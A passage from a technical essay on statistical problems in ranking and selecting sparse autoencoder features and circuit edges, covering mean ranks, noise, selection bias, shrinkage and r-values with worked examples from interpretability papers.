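| B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.150 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.043 | | 2.67 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.033 | | 3.67 |

With only A and B in the list, A leads. C and D fall between B and A on the third prompt and below both on the other two, so adding them pushes A to fourth on the third prompt and leaves B's ranks unchanged. B now leads A, although their scores haven't changed.

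Write w(x, y) for the share of prompts on which x outscores y. Since a mean rank is one plus the sum of the shares on which each other feature outscores this one, the difference between two mean ranks is

R̄_A − R̄_B = [w(B, A) − w(A, B)] + sum over other features c of [w(c, A) − w(c, B)]

The first bracket compares A with B directly. Here it is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, which favors A, while C and D each add 1/3 in favor of B. The direct comparison contributes at most one place to the difference. In a list of 10,000 features, the other 9,998 can contribute thousands of places, so they can easily determine which of the two features ranks higher.

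The same dependence affects significance tests. In *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) constructed a case where two algorithms have the same average accuracy over 20 datasets and each wins on ten. Tests that compare only those two find no evidence of a difference (p = 1). Adding three more algorithms to the comparison gave the original two mean ranks of 4 and 2.5 (1 is best), a significant difference under a standard test on mean ranks.

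The test can also miss real differences. In a simulation with 20 datasets, one algorithm was clearly better than another, and three more were far better than both. A sign test, which counts how often each of the two algorithms beats the other, detected the difference between them 94% of the time, while the test on mean ranks detected it only 4.6% of the time. The mean-rank test assumes that the difference between two mean ranks has variance m(m + 1)/(6n), for m algorithms and n datasets, as it would if every order were equally likely. With 10,000 features and 20 prompts, this means two features' mean ranks must differ by about 1,800 places to be significantly different at the 5% level, so two features near the top of the list could never qualify.

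Benavoli and colleagues also describe a case with a close parallel in sparse autoencoders. A researcher compares an existing algorithm with a new one and several weaker variants of the new one. The variants inflate the new algorithm's lead. They usually beat the old algorithm when the new one does, which puts the old one several places behind, but the new one falls only one place behind when it loses.

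Sparse autoencoders produce such variants through feature splitting, in which several similar latents divide up one concept. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, argue that these latents can get very different selection scores despite being similarly useful. Suppose that latent A has eight weaker near-copies that outscore latent B exactly when A does. If A outscores B on a share q of prompts, A's mean rank is 2 − q and B's is 1 + 9q. A therefore has the better mean rank whenever q is above 0.1, even if B outscores it on almost 90% of prompts. Real splitting should usually have a milder effect, because the pieces of a concept are often active on different texts.

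Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing two algorithms directly, with a sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, so that the other algorithms can't affect the result. For features, this works best as a check on a few borderline pairs. With five prompts, a two-sided sign test can't give a p-value below 0.0625, even if one feature wins every time. The signed-rank test is usually more powerful, but it assumes that the differences are symmetrically distributed, which rare, large effects violate. Pairwise wins also don't always produce an order. If the rankings of three features on three prompts are ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three prompts.

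### Large dictionaries and near-ties

Dictionaries of different sizes make the problem worse, because mean ranks depend on how many latents do nothing. In the earlier example with 10,000 latents, P ranked 5th on four prompts and was inactive on the fifth. Its mean rank was 1,004.1, far behind Q, which ranked 110th on all five. In a dictionary of only 1,000 latents with the same 300 active, an inactive latent has an average rank of 500.5, so P's mean rank is 104.1, ahead of Q's 110. In a dictionary of a million, P's mean rank is 100,004.1 and Q's is still 110. Adding latents that are inactive on every prompt can therefore reverse the order of P and Q.

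Dividing ranks by the size of the dictionary doesn't help, because it rescales P and Q equally. Leaving out latents that are inactive on every prompt helps somewhat, but the length of the list then depends on the choice of prompts. Median ranks and top-100 frequency are safer, because adding inactive latents doesn't change the rank of any supporter above them. Standardising each prompt's scores doesn't fully solve the problem, because the average and standard deviation are also computed from the whole list.

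Exact zeros at least produce ties, but other methods, such as mean ablation, give thousands of features tiny scores that differ mainly by noise. If 10,000 such features have scores on a prompt that are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001, changing a score near the middle by 0.0001 moves a feature about 400 places. Lowering the top feature's score from 0.30 to 0.20 doesn't change its rank. An important feature that has no effect on one prompt therefore lands almost anywhere in the middle. A change of about 0.001 in its score on that prompt can move it from 3,000th to 7,000th, which changes its mean rank over five prompts by 800 places.

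A researcher can limit this by treating all scores below the noise level as tied before ranking. That requires knowing how large the scores are, so the procedure is no longer purely rank-based.

### Scores that combine ranks and magnitudes

Several published selection methods use both kinds of information. Most select features for steering, in which the researcher raises a feature's activation to push the model's text towards a concept. Steering is roughly the reverse of ablation, but the results don't transfer directly, since a feature that is inactive on a prompt has no ablation effect there but may still steer the model well.

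*Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses rank to make a shortlist of features and magnitude to trim it. It scores each feature by how much more often it is active on task prompts than on neutral ones, and keeps the top 300. It then steers with each of these features, adds up the absolute changes in all next-token probabilities, and drops features whose average change is below 0.01. A change of 0.01 means that half a percentage point of probability has moved from some tokens to others, so the cutoff removes features that hardly affect the output, however highly they ranked. It can also remove features with rare but strong effects. For example, a feature that changes the output by 0.8 on one prompt in a hundred and does nothing on the others averages 0.008.

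In the same work, rank correlations could include some features that a regression on the required steering strengths had to leave out. These features needed more strength than the largest value tested, so their exact requirement was unknown, but they could still be ranked as tied for last place. They made up 2.7% of features in one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model and 46% in another.

A different mixture is the output score that Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, propose. They first find the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most strongly promotes when projected directly onto the vocabulary. They then amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and take whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest in the model's prediction. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, they calculate

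P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. It uses ranks of tokens within a prediction, not ranks of features within a prompt, so it has none of the properties of a mean rank described above.

The rank factor also makes almost no difference. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, it is still 0.99 at rank 2,560. A token at rank r can't have a probability above 1/r, so the factor lowers P by at most (r/|V|) × (1/r) = 1/|V|, or about 0.000004. In practice, the output score is a change in probability.

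The output score does seem to work as a filter. Arad and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B with 100 random latents from each layer and counted how many of a latent's 20 tokens appeared in each generated text. The average was about 0.5–0.6 for all latents and 1.1–1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no significant gain. The test is partly circular, though, because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens.

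They also ran a more independent test on AxBench, a steering benchmark in which another language model gives each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, reading fluently and following the instruction. The final score is their harmonic mean. The table shows the results for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

| Selection | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, as AxBench originally reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
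| No filter, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain from the filter as two- to threefold. That is roughly right against the original AxBench figures, but their own rerun is a fairer baseline, and against it the filter improved the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose latents failed the test, while the published averages for competing methods cover the full benchmark, so it is hard to tell how close sparse autoencoders came to those methods.

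### Change in token confidence

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, propose a selector based entirely on magnitude. They amplify a latent on one neutral prompt and measure how much the probability of the model's most likely token changes:

ΔC = log(highest probability before / highest probability after)

If the highest probability falls from 0.50 to 0.10, ΔC is 1.61. A negative value means the latent made the model more confident. Most latents had values close to zero, and Wang and colleagues selected from the two extremes. The measure does not depend on which token is most likely, so a latent that makes the model confident about an irrelevant word can score as well as one that promotes the intended concept.

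They tested this on 90 sparse autoencoders with 16,384 latents each, using steering scores of the AxBench type.

| Model | No selection | Output score | Change in token confidence | Gain over output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 | 41% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 | 37% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 | 13% |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the gains in the table average only 30%. They seem to have divided each difference between the two selectors by the score with no selection instead of by the output-score result. That calculation gives 71%, 63% and 24%, which average 52.6% and match the reported figure apart from rounding. So 52.52% appears to be the average gap in percentage points between the two methods' gains over no selection.

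Even the 30% may be too high, because of how they chose the latents. For each autoencoder they formed several candidate sets, such as the top one to five latents in each direction or the most extreme 1% to 20%. They tested the sets for steering and kept the best. They don't describe using separate data to choose the set, and for the output score they say only that its sets were the same size. If they picked the best of several sets for only one method, that method had an advantage unrelated to how well it identifies useful latents.

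That advantage could be large when the sets are small. If individual latents' steering scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, which is only a guess, the average score of five random latents has a standard deviation of 0.09. The best of ten independent sets would then beat a typical one by about 0.14, even if the selector were useless. In the table, the new selector leads the output score by 0.03 to 0.11. The real candidate sets overlapped, which reduces the advantage. Choosing the set on half the concepts and reporting results on the other half would remove the problem.

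The comparison doesn't test ranks against magnitudes, because both selectors measure each latent on one prompt, where sorting by rank and sorting by magnitude give the same list. If the new selector is better, it is because a change in the most likely token's probability predicts steering better than a change in the probability of the latent's own tokens.

### Partly random selections

Selecting a strict top k means assuming, for k = 100, that the feature ranked 100th is more useful than the one ranked 101st. Liu and colleagues tested this assumption on Gemma-2-2B with four existing selection methods, which rank latents by how their activations differ between desired and undesired outputs. They kept the top 50 latents, added 50 at random from roughly ranks 51 to 150, and steered with all 100. Over 32 repetitions, some of the mixed sets steered better than the strict top 100.

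That is weaker evidence against top-k selection than it sounds, because a few of the 32 mixed sets would probably win by chance even if mixed sets were slightly worse on average. A related experiment suggests that random additions do make the selected set worse on average. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing latents to make text less toxic: plain top-k selection, a core of high-ranking latents combined with random ones from a wider pool, and their own method, which adds latents whose directions are similar to those in the core. Adding similar latents should recover the pieces of split features.

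| Ranking method | Top k | Core plus random | Core plus similar latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean activation | 68.57% | 66.97% | 70.22% |
| Difference in activation frequency | 66.46% | 65.63% | 67.65% |
| Both differences | 69.10% | 64.05% | 70.14% |
| Mutual information with behaviour | 70.42% | 69.06% | 71.64% |

The random mixtures did worse than top-k selection with all four methods, and the sets with similar latents did one to two percentage points better. These small differences call for some caution, because the top-k success rates are up to six points lower than those in the paper's main results for the same model and task. But in the main results, adding similar latents also raised the average success rate in all 24 combinations of two models, four ranking methods and three tasks, and 17 of the increases were significant at the 10% level.

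Together these results suggest that the ranking contains useful information overall but that the exact order near the cutoff means little. We would expect this if many latents there had nearly equal scores, which a list of ranks would hide. The raw scores would show whether the latents on either side of the cutoff really differ. Taking more latents doesn't solve this, because selecting ten times as many lowered the success rate with every method.

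### Magnitudes worth keeping

The rankings in those experiments came from activations, not from measured effects on the output. Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence in four models. For each task, they selected up to ten latents by the gradient estimate of their effect, then ablated the set on new prompts. On every task in every model, these sets had larger average effects, ignoring sign, than sets selected by correlations, rank tests or regression coefficients.

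The rank tests in that comparison ranked activations rather than effects, so their loss is not evidence against ranking effects within each prompt. The regression coefficients lost too, although they keep magnitudes. The winning method instead estimated the effect itself. In a separate comparison of single latents, it picked the one with the largest steering response in 16 of 28 cases, while the regression coefficient did so in one.

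The coefficients' magnitudes were also badly wrong. Large coefficients were typically more than a hundred times the actual response to a small amount of steering. When Guo and colleagues used the regression to predict the effects of ablating single latents, it got the sign right for only 17% to 35% of the ablations that had any effect, counting a prediction of zero as wrong. The gradient estimate got the sign right for 91% to 97%. Gaps, signs and shares calculated from such coefficients would be misleading, so reducing the coefficients to ranks loses very little.

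## Errors at the top and bottom of the list

A feature reaches the top or bottom of a sorted list partly because of its true effect and partly because of the error in its score. The raw scores are therefore least trustworthy for the features that a researcher then studies. Using more prompts reduces these errors, but how the researcher orders the list also matters.

### Signed and absolute selection

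Signed selection sorts features by their scores and takes some from each end. Absolute selection ignores the minus signs and takes the features with the largest values, so strong supporters and suppressors both rank at the top.

Suppose a model has ten supporters with effects between 0.30 and 0.50, two suppressors at −0.20, and thousands of features near zero. The top ten features by absolute score are all supporters. Taking five features from each end of the signed list finds both suppressors, but it leaves out five supporters with larger effects and includes three features with effects near zero. Absolute selection works for a researcher who wants the largest effects in either direction, but signed selection is better if the researcher also wants to find suppressors. Absolute selection is more likely to miss suppressors when effects are measured in probability, because their scores can't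 go far below zero.

The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. If a feature scores +0.1 on half the prompts and −0.1 on the rest, its average score is zero, but its average absolute score is 0.1. Noise raises the average absolute score in the same way. With normal noise of standard deviation σ, the absolute scores of a feature with no effect average about 0.8σ, however many prompts are used. Averaging before taking the absolute value avoids this, because the feature's average score approaches zero as prompts are added.

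### Two benchmark scores that need different orders

Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers have used the word "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some want to find the components that help a model do a task, and others want to find every component that affects the task, including the harmful ones. Mueller and colleagues therefore score each method twice in their benchmark, *MIB*, once for each goal.

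Both scores start from a circuit, a set of edges that stays intact while the researcher ablates everything else. If m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated, the circuit's faithfulness is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

A value of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the model's preference for the right answer, and 1 means it matches the full model. A circuit that leaves out suppressors can score above 1.

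Mueller and colleagues build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot f against k, the share of edges kept. The performance score (CPR, for integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The distance score (CMD, for integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and zero is best:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

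Edges are added in order of signed score for CPR and absolute score for CMD. An invented model illustrates why. Its four edges have effects of 3, 1.5, 0.5 and −2, which add up to a full-model score of 3.

| Edges kept | f, signed order | f, absolute order | f, mixed order (3, 1.5, −2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.33 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
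| Average f | 1.29 | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Average distance from 1 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The signed order gives the best performance because it adds the suppressor last. The absolute order stays closer to the full model than the signed order does, but not as close as the mixed order, because it adds the suppressor second, before enough supporters are in place to balance it. A method can therefore get a mediocre distance score even if it measures every effect perfectly.

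This may be why a method can do well on one score but not the other. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, introduced a gradient method with an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method that covered all the tasks. Its CMD was only about as good as that of existing methods. They suggest that the new method is better at telling positive effects from negative ones, which doesn't help once the researcher has removed the signs.

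Neither score is very informative about short lists. Both areas weight equal ranges of k equally, so circuits with under 1% of the edges get only 1% of the weight, and those with more than half get 50%. Random circuits get a CPR of 0.25 to 0.32. A method would score 0.25 if its circuits recovered nothing at any size up to 50% and the curve then rose in a straight line to the full model.

### Edges whose sign changes

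A ranking by signed score is reliable only if the signs are. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) used EAP-IG, a refined form of attribution patching, to score edges on ten samples of prompts from the same task. Scores were positive on some samples and negative on others for 9.1% of edges on the name task in GPT-2, and for 6.5% on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5. These figures exclude edges whose average score was practically zero.

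Ten samples are a fairly strict test of an edge's sign. If the samples are independent, an edge whose true effect is two standard errors from zero has a 21% chance of changing sign at least once, and an edge with no effect is almost certain to change sign. Most edges therefore had reliable signs on these tasks, although a gradient estimate can have the same wrong sign on every sample.

Nikankin and colleagues then filtered out the inconsistent edges. They drew ten bootstrap samples of the training prompts, scored every edge on each sample, and kept an edge only if a confidence interval for its score lay entirely on one side of a threshold. The table shows validation results with this filter added to the benchmark's usual selection procedure.

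| Task and model | CPR, no filter | CPR, filter | CMD, no filter | CMD, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Names, Qwen-2.5 | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Names, Gemma-2 | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Easy science questions, Gemma-2 | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

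The filter improved performance in all six settings, by between 1% and 16%, but worsened the distance score in four of them. On the name task in Qwen-2.5, the distance grew elevenfold. A likely reason is that matching the full model requires many weak and inconsistent edges as well as the strong ones, and the filter keeps the weak and inconsistent ones out of the large circuits that dominate the score. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, discussing a version that combined the filter with other changes, suggests that removing inconsistent components may act as regularisation and bring a circuit closer to the whole model. The validation results support this in only two of the six settings.

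The filter is also much weaker than it looks. The interval is

μₑ ± 1.96 × σₑ / √τ

where μₑ and σₑ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's scores over τ bootstrap samples. But σₑ is already an estimate of the standard error, since it measures how much the average score varies from one sample of prompts to another. Dividing it by √τ gives the uncertainty about the centre of the bootstrap distribution, which the researcher can make as small as they like by resampling the same prompts more often.

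With τ = 10, the interval is about a third of the correct width. If the threshold is zero, an edge with no true effect passes about 55% of the time instead of 5%. With 1,000 resamples, such edges would pass about 95% of the time, so the filter would remove almost none of them. The correct interval is μₑ ± 1.96σₑ, preferably computed from more than ten resamples so that σₑ is reliable. It would remove many more edges, but these results don't show whether that would raise or lower the performance score.

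For the distance score, Nikankin and colleagues propose a positive-negative ratio. For a circuit of k edges and a ratio of 0.6, they first take the 0.6k edges with the highest positive scores, then fill the remaining places by absolute score. The ratio sets a minimum share of supporters, since the second step can add more. In the four-edge example, reserving two thirds of the places, rounded up, for supporters produces the mixed order.

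In practice the gains were small. Nikankin and colleagues chose the best ratio for each setting on validation data, and it reduced the distance in three of the six. They also combined the ratio with an optimiser that searches for the connected set of edges with the highest total score. On test data, this combination beat the usual procedure by 1% to 5% in four settings and did worse by 3% and 16% in the other two.

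### Uneven noise

The errors discussed so far are in the signs of individual edges. The list as a whole can also be wrong if some features have much noisier scores than others.

Suppose 10,000 features have no true effect, and their scores on each prompt are normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher measures 1,000 of them on one prompt each and the other 9,000 on 25 prompts each. The averages then have a standard error of 1 in the small group and 0.2 in the large group.

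The highest average in the large group is likely to be about 0.77. About 220 features in the small group will score higher than that by chance, and the tenth-highest will be at around 2.3, which is more than 11 standard errors from zero for a feature in the large group. Essentially all of the top ten and bottom ten, and the next 200 or so places at each end, therefore come from the 10% of features that the researcher measured least precisely.

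Sorting the averages doesn't help, because it keeps their order. Ranking features within each prompt doesn't help here either. If a feature has only one prompt, its mean rank is its rank on that prompt, and about ten of the 1,000 single-prompt features will land in the top 1% by luck. For a feature with 25 prompts, a mean rank that high would be more than eight standard errors from the middle.

*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) gives the classic parallel. Small schools were common among the best-performing American schools, and foundations spent heavily on splitting large schools into smaller ones. Wainer and a colleague examined fifth-grade reading scores at 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 highest-scoring schools were among the smallest 3%, four times their share of all schools, but so were nine of the 50 lowest-scoring schools. Size made almost no difference to fifth-grade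 scores overall. Small schools were overrepresented at both extremes because averages over fewer pupils vary more. Wainer found the same pattern in kidney cancer, where both the highest and the lowest rates are mostly in thinly populated rural counties.

The mistake was visible in the bottom 50 schools. A researcher can check a list of ablation scores the same way, by comparing the number of prompts, or the standard error, at the two ends of the list with those in the middle. If features measured on few prompts are concentrated at both ends, noise is probably responsible.

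Sparse autoencoder latents easily produce this situation, because some are active on far more prompts than others. If the researcher averages each latent's scores only over the prompts where it is active, the rare latents have the noisiest averages. If inactive prompts count as zeros, a latent active on only one of 25 prompts has its single score divided by 25, which cuts the standard deviation of its average to 0.04. The frequently active latents then fill both ends of the list instead. The first average estimates how much a latent matters when it is active, while the second estimates its true effect over all prompts.

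Equal numbers of prompts don't guarantee equal noise either, because some features' scores vary more from prompt to prompt than others'.

### Why selected effects look too large

Even when every feature is equally noisy, the selected scores are biased. The average of any one feature's scores is an unbiased estimate before selection, but choosing the highest averages favours features whose errors happened to be positive. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (Efron, 2011) starts from the observation that the largest few of many estimates are likely to overestimate their true values substantially. At the bottom of a signed list the bias is negative, so suppressors look stronger than they are.

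If 10,000 features have no effect and their scores are pure normal noise, the largest score will be about 3.85 standard errors above zero on average. The same score would look like overwhelming evidence of an effect if the researcher had tested only one feature, because its one-sided p-value is about 0.00006.

When true effects vary too, the bias depends on how much of the spread in the scores is real. Suppose the true effects have a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and the noise in each average has variance s². Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that, for independent noise, puts the expected overstatement of the highest-scoring candidate at

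κ × s² / √(τ² + s²)

Here κ is the expected maximum of a set of independent standard normal draws, one per candidate. It is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 3.85 for 10,000. The table applies this to 10,000 features with τ² = 0.25 and a noise variance of 1 on each prompt.

| Prompts per feature | Highest average score | True effect of that feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.30 | 0.86 |
| 25 | 2.07 | 1.79 |

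The largest true effect in the list would be about 1.93. With one prompt per feature, the top-ranked feature has a true effect less than half that size, but its measured effect is more than twice 1.93. With 25 prompts per feature, the top-ranked feature has a true effect of nearly 1.93, and its measured effect exceeds its true effect by about 16%.

Hu and Tang measured the selection bias in systems where a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps the version that scores best. When they chose among four rewrites using 16 test questions, the winner's real advantage over the average rewrite was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. Selecting features by their measured effects involves the same step, but a sweep over thousands of latents has far more candidates that could score well by chance.

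A milder case appears in the results of Nikankin and colleagues. For the performance score, they chose bootstrap filtering with the optimiser, which beat the usual procedure by an average of 7% on validation data. On test data, the average gain was only 2%, and the gain shrank in all six settings. They chose among only a few combinations, so differences between the two datasets may explain part of the drop.

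They also noticed that the optimiser found circuits with much higher total edge scores than the usual procedure did, but these circuits were not much better. They attribute this to a gap between the scores and the edges' real importance. A more thorough search for high scores also selects more edges whose scores are too high because of error.

### Fresh prompts

The simplest remedy is to select features on one set of prompts and report their effects from another. The errors that got a feature selected don't carry over to new prompts, so the new average is unbiased. Rescoring 20 selected features on 100 new prompts takes only 2,000 ablated runs.

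Fresh prompts correct the reported effects but don't improve the selection, so a feature that noise pushed out of the top 20 stays out. The new estimates are also noisy. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in a system's reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points. If the researcher then picks the best of the 20 features by their fresh scores, the bias returns. If all 20 were equally good, the highest fresh score would be about 1.9 standard errors too high on average.

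The remedy fails when the scores are biased for reasons other than sampling. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines decisions such as assigning refugees to cities, where analysts use a statistical model to predict the outcomes of assignments that never happened. In a simulation where no assignment policy could beat a random one, the usual methods still estimated employment gains of around 60%. The paper shows that using separate data to choose and evaluate a policy removes the overstatement only if the predictions are unbiased.

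Attribution patching has the same weakness, because a head's gradient error tends to recur on new prompts. The final estimate should therefore come from real ablations, even if the selection used gradients.

### Z-scores

A z-score, which is a feature's average score divided by its standard error, accounts for uneven noise. In the example with 10,000 useless features, every z-score has the same distribution, so the 1,000 features with one prompt would fill about one of the top ten places instead of all ten.

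But a z-score measures the evidence that an effect exists, which grows with both the size of the effect and the number of prompts. The table compares three invented features. The noise has a variance of 1 on each prompt, and the last three columns assume that the true effects in the whole list are normally distributed with mean zero and variance 0.25.

| Feature | Prompts | Average score | Z-score | Shrunken estimate | Chance of being in the true top 10% | Chance of being in the true top 0.1% |
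|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 30% | 0.5% |
| V | 25 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.69 | 60% | 0.0002% |
| W | 400 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 0.30 | Almost zero | Almost zero |

Feature W has the highest z-score, although its effect is almost certainly small. Sorting by z-score tends to fill the ends of the list with well-measured features, just as sorting by average score tends to fill them with badly measured ones. *Making the cut* (Henderson and Newton, 2013) describes both tendencies in genomics, where p-values play the role of z-scores.

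Z-scores also need a standard error, which a researcher can't calculate from one prompt or estimate reliably from three. If a feature's three scores happen to be 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012, its z-score is 19. It helps to pool information about noise across features, as the empirical Bayes t-statistic does across genes. Z-scores are good for removing features whose effects could be noise, but they are a poor way to rank the features that remain.

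### Shrinkage

Shrinkage pulls each noisy estimate towards the group average, and pulls harder when the estimate is noisier. If the true effects are normal with mean m and variance τ² (the prior), and an average X̄ has noise variance s², the best estimate of the true effect is

m + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (X̄ − m)

This example uses m = 0, τ² = 0.25 and a noise variance of 1 on each prompt. Feature U has one prompt, so its estimate is multiplied by 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 and falls from 2.0 to 0.40. Feature V has 25 prompts, so its noise variance is 1/25 = 0.04. Its estimate is multiplied by 0.25/0.29 = 0.86 and falls only from 0.8 to 0.69. V now ranks first, although its average score is less than half of U's. W barely changes and ranks last.

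The sign of a feature's effect can be uncertain. By the same calculation, feature U, which scored 2.0, still has a 19% chance of being a suppressor, while V has a chance of about 0.01%.

If every feature has the same noise, shrinkage leaves the order of the scores unchanged (when m is zero, it multiplies them all by the same factor). It then corrects the reported sizes but not the selection. Shrinkage can change the order only when some features are noisier than others.

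The researcher can estimate τ² from the list by taking the variance of all the averages and subtracting the average noise variance. In the list of 10,000 useless features, these two variances are about equal, so τ² is close to zero and every estimate shrinks almost to zero, whereas ranks and z-scores would still produce a top ten. Hu and Tang used this kind of estimate on their best-scoring rewrites. With 16 test questions, the unadjusted advantages were 5.0 percentage points too high on average, and shrinkage brought them within 0.6 points of the held-out average.

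The formula shrinks large real effects far too much and noise far too little when the true effects are far from normally distributed, as is likely for ablation scores. Suppose 99% of features have no effect and the other 1% have normally distributed effects with a standard deviation of 5. The variance over the whole list is still 0.25, so the formula still multiplies a one-prompt score by 0.2. A score of 10 is ten standard errors from zero and almost certainly reflects a real effect, but the formula reduces it to 2.0, when the correct estimate is 9.6. A score of 2.0 is almost certainly noise, but the formula reduces it only to 0.40, when the correct estimate is 0.03.

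Tweedie's formula, the subject of Efron's paper, avoids choosing a shape for the true effects. If p(z) is the density of all the observed scores and the noise variance is 1, the best estimate of the true effect behind a score z is

z + (slope of log p at z)

Where scores become rarer as they get larger, the slope is negative and the formula lowers the estimate. In the normal example, the one-prompt scores have variance 1.25, so the slope at 2.0 is −2.0/1.25 = −1.6 and the estimate is again 0.40. When most features do nothing and a few have large effects, the curve of log p falls steeply near the middle and flattens further out, so the formula shrinks flukes a lot and large scores very little. The correction to one estimate therefore uses the distribution of all the others, as *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* explains for genetic studies.

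That slope is hard to estimate at the ends of the list, where there are few scores. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) also warns that an arbitrary smooth curve fitted to the scores may not correspond to any possible distribution of true effects. The correct estimate of a feature's effect always rises with its observed score, but an estimate from a badly fitted curve can fall as the score rises, which would rank a feature below another with a lower score and the same noise. Features tested on different numbers of prompts need separate curves or a model that includes each feature's noise.

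Efron's approach also assumes that errors are independent across estimates, as *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) points out. Ablation scores often break this assumption because all the features share the same prompts and intact run. If one odd prompt inflates the scores of hundreds of related latents, the spread of those scores looks like real variation, and the method shrinks the scores too little.

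### The chance of belonging at the top

Shrinkage gives the best guess of each feature's effect, but sorting features by those guesses introduces a different bias. If a feature was tested on few prompts, its estimate shrinks almost to the average, so it rarely reaches the top of the list even if its true effect is very large. Gelman and Price (1999) studied this problem with maps of disease rates in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*. The areas with the highest and lowest raw rates were poorly sampled ones, but after adjustment the extremes tended to be well-sampled areas.

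For example, feature V has a higher shrunken estimate than feature U and is twice as likely to be in the true top 10%. But to be in the top 0.1% (the best ten of 10,000), a feature needs a true effect above about 1.55. V almost certainly falls short, because its effect was measured on 25 prompts and is precisely estimated at about 0.69. U probably falls short too, but it was measured on only one prompt, so its effect is much less certain and has about a 1 in 190 chance of being large enough. U is therefore the better candidate for a very short list, and the obvious next step is to measure it on more prompts.

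Henderson and Newton turn this into a general method. For each possible list length, they calculate each unit's probability of truly belonging on the list and sort the units by that probability. A unit's r-value is the length of the shortest list that includes it, as a fraction of all the units. If the model of effects and noise is right, the resulting lists of every length overlap with the true ones as much as possible on average.

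Free throws in professional basketball illustrate the problem. In the 2013–14 season, 13 of 461 players made every free throw they attempted, but their median number of attempts was only four, compared with 82 for the whole league. The usual remedy is to require a minimum number of successful throws. The broadcaster ESPN set it at 125, which excluded a player who had made 105 out of 116. Halfway through the season, Brian Roberts had made all 18 of his attempts. Shrinkage ranked him 12th and the r-value ranked him 2nd, and he finished with the highest percentage of any player who met the minimum. One player is weak evidence, but in simulations based on the full season, r-values also identified the best shooters more accurately than raw or shrunken percentages.

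Researchers who score features often set a similar minimum, for example by ignoring latents active on fewer than ten prompts. This rule is easy to apply and removes the worst flukes, but it also removes any rare latent with a strong effect.

R-values depend on the assumed distribution even more than shrinkage does, because they use the probability of extreme effects. Henderson and Newton found that r-values did worse when the true effects had heavier tails than the assumed normal distribution, and they recommend checking the model's fit first. For sparse autoencoder latents, a mixture with most effects at or near zero and a small share spread widely on both sides would be a better starting point than a single normal distribution.

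## How many prompts a stable selection needs

A researcher needs enough prompts in the original sweep to keep noise from pushing important features off the list. The number depends mainly on how small the gaps between the features' effects are compared with the noise.

### Separating two features

Suppose that two features' scores have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ from prompt to prompt. If a researcher measures each feature on its own n prompts, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

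√((σ₁² + σ₂²) / n)

Setting the gap between the true effects equal to z of these standard errors and solving for n gives

n = (z / gap)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²)

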